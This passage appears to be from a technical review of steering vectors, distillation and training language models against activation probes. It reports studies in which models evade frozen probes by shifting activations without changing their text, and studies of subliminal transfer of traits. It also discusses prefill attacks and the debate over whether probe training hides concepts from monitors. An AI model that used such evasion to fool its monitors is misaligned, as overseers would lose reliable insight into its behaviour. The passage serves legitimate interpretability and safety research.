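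In a recent case, a weight change amounted to steering with a variable strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tended to get stuck repeating itself, by writing a program that edited the model's weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. This is the rank-one change from the first table. Astra had found the direction by comparing short synthetic texts with and without repetition. Keeping that direction but training a separate vector to set the strength improved the model further.

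### How closely can steering match fine-tuning?

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive conditions under which changing activations has the same effect as changing weights. Take a simple feed-forward block with output W₂φ(W₁h). A small change δ to its input changes the output by about

W₂ D W₁ δ,

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of φ at each neuron. Small changes to the weights instead change the output by about

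W₂ D (ΔW₁) h + (ΔW₂) φ(W₁h).

Steering reproduces the first term if W₁δ = (ΔW₁)h. Since (ΔW₁)h depends on h, δ generally has to depend on h too. A constant vector is enough only when (ΔW₁)h is the same for every input. The second term comes from changing the block's output weights, and steering before the block generally can't reproduce it. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the block, once its output has been added to the residual stream.

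Their method changes each activation from h to h + BAh, where A computes eight numbers from h and B maps them to the vector that is added. They learn a separate A and B for every layer. This is much closer to LoRA than to adding a constant vector, although they call it steering. On six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and reading, the method's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It trained about 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

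They also tested simpler versions. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning with one constant vector per layer, depending on the model, and 0.9 to 2.8 points below with a rank-one change per layer. The rank-one version did better in three of the four models, most clearly in Gemma 3 1B, where the gap shrank from 4.7 points to 1.5. Making the readings nonlinear added little in the models with at least 1.7 billion parameters.

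Some of these small gaps are less informative than they seem. Full fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B scored only 51.4 per cent on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, so guessing would score nearly as well. A reinforcement learning experiment is more informative because it includes the score before training. A small reasoning model solved 10.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems before training, 84.3 per cent after training with linear steering, and 81.5 per cent after training with LoRA.

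The derivation holds only for small changes, because it ignores terms that grow with the square of the change. The benchmark results don't depend on this approximation, because Adila and colleagues trained the steering directly on each task instead of calculating it from a fine-tuned model's weights. But for the same reason, similar accuracy doesn't show that the steered and fine-tuned models would behave alike on other inputs.

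Even without the approximation, the two methods can produce different functions. A block outputs its input x plus a computed part F(x). Suppose F(x) = max(0, x), so that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of −1 gives −1. Fine-tuning the output weight can double F(x), giving 3 and −1. Linear steering after the block can only multiply the whole sum by a number, so turning the 2 into 3 would also turn the −1 into −1.5. Steering can, however, double both results to 4 and −2, which fine-tuning the output weight cannot do.

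Training the steering and the weights together can combine these abilities, but at first it helped little because the steering and the weight changes learned nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues then forced the two to learn perpendicular directions. This version had the highest or tied-highest score in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, usually leading by less than a percentage point.

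## What happens when a classifier is distilled into the weights?

A steering vector or a probe works only while someone keeps adding the vector or computing the score. Distillation removes this need by training a student model until its own weights reproduce what a teacher computes, after which the student runs without the teacher.

The teacher can be a steering vector, in which case the student learns to behave as it would with the vector added. It can also be a classifier, whose score is used as a loss, as a reward, or to label the better of two replies. Unlike a vector, which specifies how activations should move, a classifier specifies only which outputs are acceptable, so how the model produces them is determined during training.

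### Putting a steering vector into a layer

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, wanted a model to admit ignorance instead of inventing answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many factual questions. A question counted as known if at least seven answers were right, and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. The steering vector v is the average activation for unknown questions minus the average for known ones. Each question then gets a target activation:

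unknown question: h + αv

known question: h − αv.

Training adjusts part of a single layer to bring its output close to these targets, and uses no other loss.

Because the sign differs between the two groups, the layer has to distinguish unknown questions from known ones. Suppose for simplicity that training could only add (w · h + b)v to the activation. The loss would then be |v|² times that of a linear probe fitted by least squares to predict α for unknown questions and −α for known ones. In the terms of the first section, the layer would read along the filter and push along the pattern. In the complaint example with α = ½, it would add ½(x − y − 1) times (3, 1), which moves the ordinary message at (1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5) and the complaint at (4, 2) to (5.5, 2.5). CASAL therefore distils a small classifier along with the vector. This classifier need not be linear, because the trained layer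 contains a nonlinearity.

On held-out questions from PopQA, a factual question set, the share of unknown questions that the model answered wrongly fell from 74 to 23 per cent. Accuracy on known questions also fell, from 91 to 84 per cent. Conventional fine-tuning gave similar results, but CASAL needed only 640 examples to match what the other methods achieved with 12,800. A model trained on a second dataset, TriviaQA, wrongly answered 12 per cent of the unknown questions in a third, EntityQA. The size of the improvement there is unclear, because the starting figures listed for EntityQA are identical to those for part of TriviaQA.

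Adding a constant vector reduced invented answers about as well as CASAL did, but adding it in late layers cut accuracy on known questions from about 90 to about 10 per cent. A gated vector, added only for unknown questions, might have avoided this loss without changing the weights.

### A steered model as the teacher

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, distil the effect of steering on the model's predictions. They sampled 2,048 attempts at mathematics problems and computed a direction d from the attempts that reached the right answer within a token budget to all the others, reversed so that it points towards success. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that replaces h with h + α|h|d at every token. The student writes its own solution, and at each token training reduces

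Σ p_teacher(z) · log [p_teacher(z) / p_student(z)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token z. The sum is zero when the two models make the same predictions. (In practice, Lu and colleagues also cap each term.)

Distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions from 67.6 to 71.9 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for a standard reinforcement learning method. The student also had the highest average for each of the other four models tested. Accuracy fell during training when the direction was random or reversed, so the gain depended on the direction. The main comparison leaves out the steered teacher, so it is hard to tell whether the student did better than steering or only matched it.

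Although the vector was constant, the student had to learn different changes in different contexts. Where a solution expressed uncertainty, the teacher made "probably" less likely and "wait" more likely. In final answers, it made "but" less likely and "therefore" more likely.

A model can also pick up a steering vector that nobody intended to teach. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This effect, called subliminal learning, is puzzling because the numbers have no apparent connection with owls and because it rarely occurs when the teacher and student are different models.

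Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared two vectors in Qwen2.5-7B: the average change that the instruction made to the teacher's activations, and the average change that fine-tuning made to the student's. The two became closely aligned during training, while the similarity was only about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the effect. Undoing the student's change along the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

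Of 16 animals, students usually came to prefer those whose vectors steered the original model well. Students also learned random steering vectors, but these caused no recognisable change in behaviour. Blank and colleagues suggest that a vector has both a meaningful effect and side effects specific to one model. Filtering out every mention of owls leaves the side effects in the numbers, and a student with the same starting weights can reduce its prediction error by learning the whole vector.

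Like the models fine-tuned on risky choices in the previous section, these students were trained with LoRA but learned something close to one direction. But the result depends on the training method. Fine-tuning all the weights did not produce subliminal learning in the three models tested, and neither did plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight, unlike common optimisers. Distilling a vector therefore makes steering more convenient, but it does not give the student a boundary that the teacher lacked.

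### Using a probe to grade replies

Training can use a classifier in two ways, with different risks. If the classifier reads a frozen copy of the model and its score is used only to rank or reward finished replies, training can improve the student's score only by changing the text it writes. If training follows the gradient of the score through the student's own activations, it can also improve the score by changing those activations without changing the text.

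Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried both. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and used a linear probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 per cent. When they used a fine-tuned text classifier to pick the replies instead, the share fell to 11 per cent.

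This closely matches the comparison between one direction and a full classifier, but it favours the classifier, which also labelled the probe's training data and graded the final replies. The difference was three replies out of 100, from a single training run. Adding the probe's score directly to the loss had much less effect. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 per cent, and with the added penalty the share still rose to 35 per cent.

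Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to replace a much more expensive grader. Their aim was to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracted about 5 million claims from the model's answers and checked them by searching the web, finding about 23 per cent unsupported. Prasad and colleagues then trained four probes on the model's activations:

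- one finds the claims in a text;
- one predicts whether a claim is false;
- one predicts whether a correction fixes the error;
- one predicts whether a retraction withdraws the right claim.

When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes a short passage that maintains, corrects or retracts it. The third or fourth probe supplies the reward, which is multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. During training, these probes read the frozen base model's activations as it processes the passage, which is the safer of the two approaches.

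The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, but the trained model without any probes accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. Correcting and retracting claims accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. These figures rely on choosing the best of 32 proposed passages for each flagged claim. The same Gemini-based procedure produced the training labels and the evaluation, so its errors could affect both.

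Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Selecting passages with the probes also gave better results than having Gemma grade its own passages in words, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 passages to choose from. But the probes combine information from many tokens through learned attention, so their success isn't evidence that a single direction can be used to judge a correction.

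### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the riskier method, in which the gradient passes through the student's own activations. It also varies the shape of the probe's boundary, so it is the most useful study here for separating the effect of a nonlinear boundary from the effect of training the weights.

A probe gives each token of a reply a score

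z(h) = w · φ(h) + b,

where a positive score means harmful or dishonest. For a linear probe, φ(h) is just h. For a nonlinear one, φ(h) = max(0, Eh + e), which is a layer of neurons whose weights E and e come from the initial fit. The study's main comparison is between a single linear probe and a nonlinear polytope with 16 faces. The polytope computes 16 scores from the neurons and flags a token if any of them is positive, as the detector with three flat boundaries did in an earlier section.

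At each step, the model writes replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. Training then changes a LoRA adapter to reduce

average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β · drift.

The first part of the loss is zero once every score is −1 or lower, so it doesn't specify where in the accepted region an activation should be. The drift term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's. Training uses no example refusals, and the loss doesn't specify what a good reply would look like.

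The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed. The researchers trained the probes at one layer, on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from the public dataset BeaverTails. After each update to the model, they either kept the probe as it was (frozen), trained it further on the changed model's representations of the same replies (updated), or trained a new one (retrained).

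Frozen probes failed because a model could lower every score without changing its text. Suppose harmful replies score 2, with a loss of 3, and harmless ones score −2, with a loss of 0. A shift that lowers every score by 3 gives −1 and −5, which makes both losses zero, and later layers can compensate for the shift. An updated probe would move its threshold to −3 on the old scale, giving the harmful replies a score of 2 again. The real models' activations moved in much this way. The frozen probe's loss went to zero while the models continued to give harmful replies, and harmful and harmless activations remained separable.

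The table shows results on 40 harmful requests held out from training and model selection. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. In the prefill attack, the attacker starts the reply with an offer of a step-by-step guide. Each trained model is the version that was least harmful on a separate set of requests, among those that kept at least 95 per cent of the original performance on general benchmarks.

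| Training | Mistral, direct request | Mistral, prefill | Llama, direct request | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
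| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for instructed lying. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its answers to plain questions. The share of honest responses rose from 47 per cent to 63 per cent with an updated linear probe, 70 per cent with the updated nonlinear polytope, and 75 per cent with a linear polytope, which has several flat faces in the original activation space. In one example, when a user demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model made up whistleblowers, while a trained model responded that the animal was real.

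### Did the shape of the boundary matter?

Updating or retraining the probe reduced the direct-request scores by at least 0.3 in every case. The polytope's advantage over the linear probe was smaller and less consistent. In Llama, the polytope scored lower than the linear probe when the probes were updated (0.05 against 0.22) but higher when they were retrained (0.22 against 0.10).

Some of these gaps may be noise. In a later test with the same 40 requests, the same Llama models scored 0.13 and 0.35 with updated probes, and 0.38 and 0.20 with retrained ones. The order was the same in both tests, but individual scores moved by as much as 0.16. Across all the saved versions, the four detector types had about the same trade-off between harmlessness and general performance. Changing the number of faces from 1 to 64 also made little difference. The honesty results are weak evidence that several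 faces can help, because the gap of 12 answers out of 100 is modest and the best detector there had no nonlinear neurons.

A comparison with two steering methods on Mistral, using the same training pairs, supports the same conclusion. One method adds a difference-of-means vector at run time, and the other moves each activation back inside the 16-face polytope. Both leave the model's weights fixed. Training the weights against even a single linear probe gave a better trade-off than either method, even though the probe's boundary is flat, unlike the polytope's.

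This doesn't mean that a single direction was enough, because the linear probe was updated during training and turned by up to about 90 degrees. Each version had a flat boundary, but the model had to satisfy a long sequence of versions, and a shift that fooled one would not necessarily fool the next. The trainable layers below the probe can also compute new combinations of features, which no fixed direction can do.

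A detector's shape may still matter in other cases. On the original models, the linear probe and the polytope separated harmful from harmless activations about equally well, so a bent boundary could add little on these examples. It would add more in the truth-and-negation example. Suppose a model learns to avoid whatever the rule a + b > ½ flags as false. That rule wrongly flags "Paris is not in Spain", so the model could avoid being flagged by giving up negation altogether. A detector that also uses the product ab would let the model keep the true negated sentence.

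How a probe combines tokens may also affect how easily a model evades it. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that models trained by reinforcement learning evaded ordinary linear probes but not probes that used attention or took the highest score over tokens.

### Can one still read the concept afterwards?

Many safety researchers worry that training against a probe will teach a model to hide what the probe detects. Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) replies that studying such methods is a normal part of safety research. He doesn't know whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

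In the updated-probe experiments, the concept remained easy to read from the trained models. New linear probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, within 0.03 of the AUROCs for the original models. Wehner and Fritz found something similar for toxicity: new probes had an AUROC of 0.93 when the model had been trained with replies chosen by one probe, compared with 0.77 when the text classifier had chosen the replies.

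Harmfulness probably remained readable because the loss applies only to replies that the model writes during training. Once the model stops writing harmful replies, nothing in the loss rewards it for confusing harmful and harmless text in general. But the tests of the new probes also used text from datasets or from the original model. They show that a trained model still represents harm in text it did not write, but they do not show that a probe would detect the trained model's own remaining harmful replies.

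### A recipe instead of a refusal

The models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused harmful requests. In the selected versions with updated probes, at most 1 per cent of replies to these requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like harmful answers but had no usable content, such as a program that called nonexistent functions. Many replies were broken text, especially those from Mistral. A request for fake product reviews produced a list of numbers up to 61 with nothing beside them.

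The probes learned to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and by that standard the model learned the intended boundary, because a recipe is a harmless reply. The researchers presumably also wanted the model to recognise a harmful request and decline it, but the loss had no term for this, so a list of numbers satisfied it as well as a polite refusal did. Even the boundary between harmful and harmless replies may be partly about vocabulary. When the researchers applied a new probe to one of the cooking replies, the reply scored as harmless on average, but its highest score was on the word "bomb". After the honesty training, by contrast, replies stayed coherent and on topic.

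The learned behaviour was also fragile. Fine-tuning the polytope-trained Llama on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama, with its refusals intact, only went from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training may easily override the small LoRA change, but have not tested this. Removing the refusal direction, by contrast, had almost no effect on the models trained with updated probes, perhaps because they did not rely on refusing.

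None of these studies directly compares a single direction with a distilled classifier on hard borderline cases. The closest evidence comes from 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. Mistral refused 5 per cent of them when trained with updated linear probes and 1 per cent when trained with updated polytopes. Llama refused none with the probes and 6 per cent with the polytopes, so neither detector was consistently better. However, the test measures refusals, and a model that answers alarming requests with recipes could pass it without understanding the question.

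A more informative test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful, and check whether each reply answers the question. It would train a linear and a nonlinear detector on the same labels, and use each detector both at run time and as a training signal. It would also need a concept that a linear probe demonstrably can't separate at the chosen layer.
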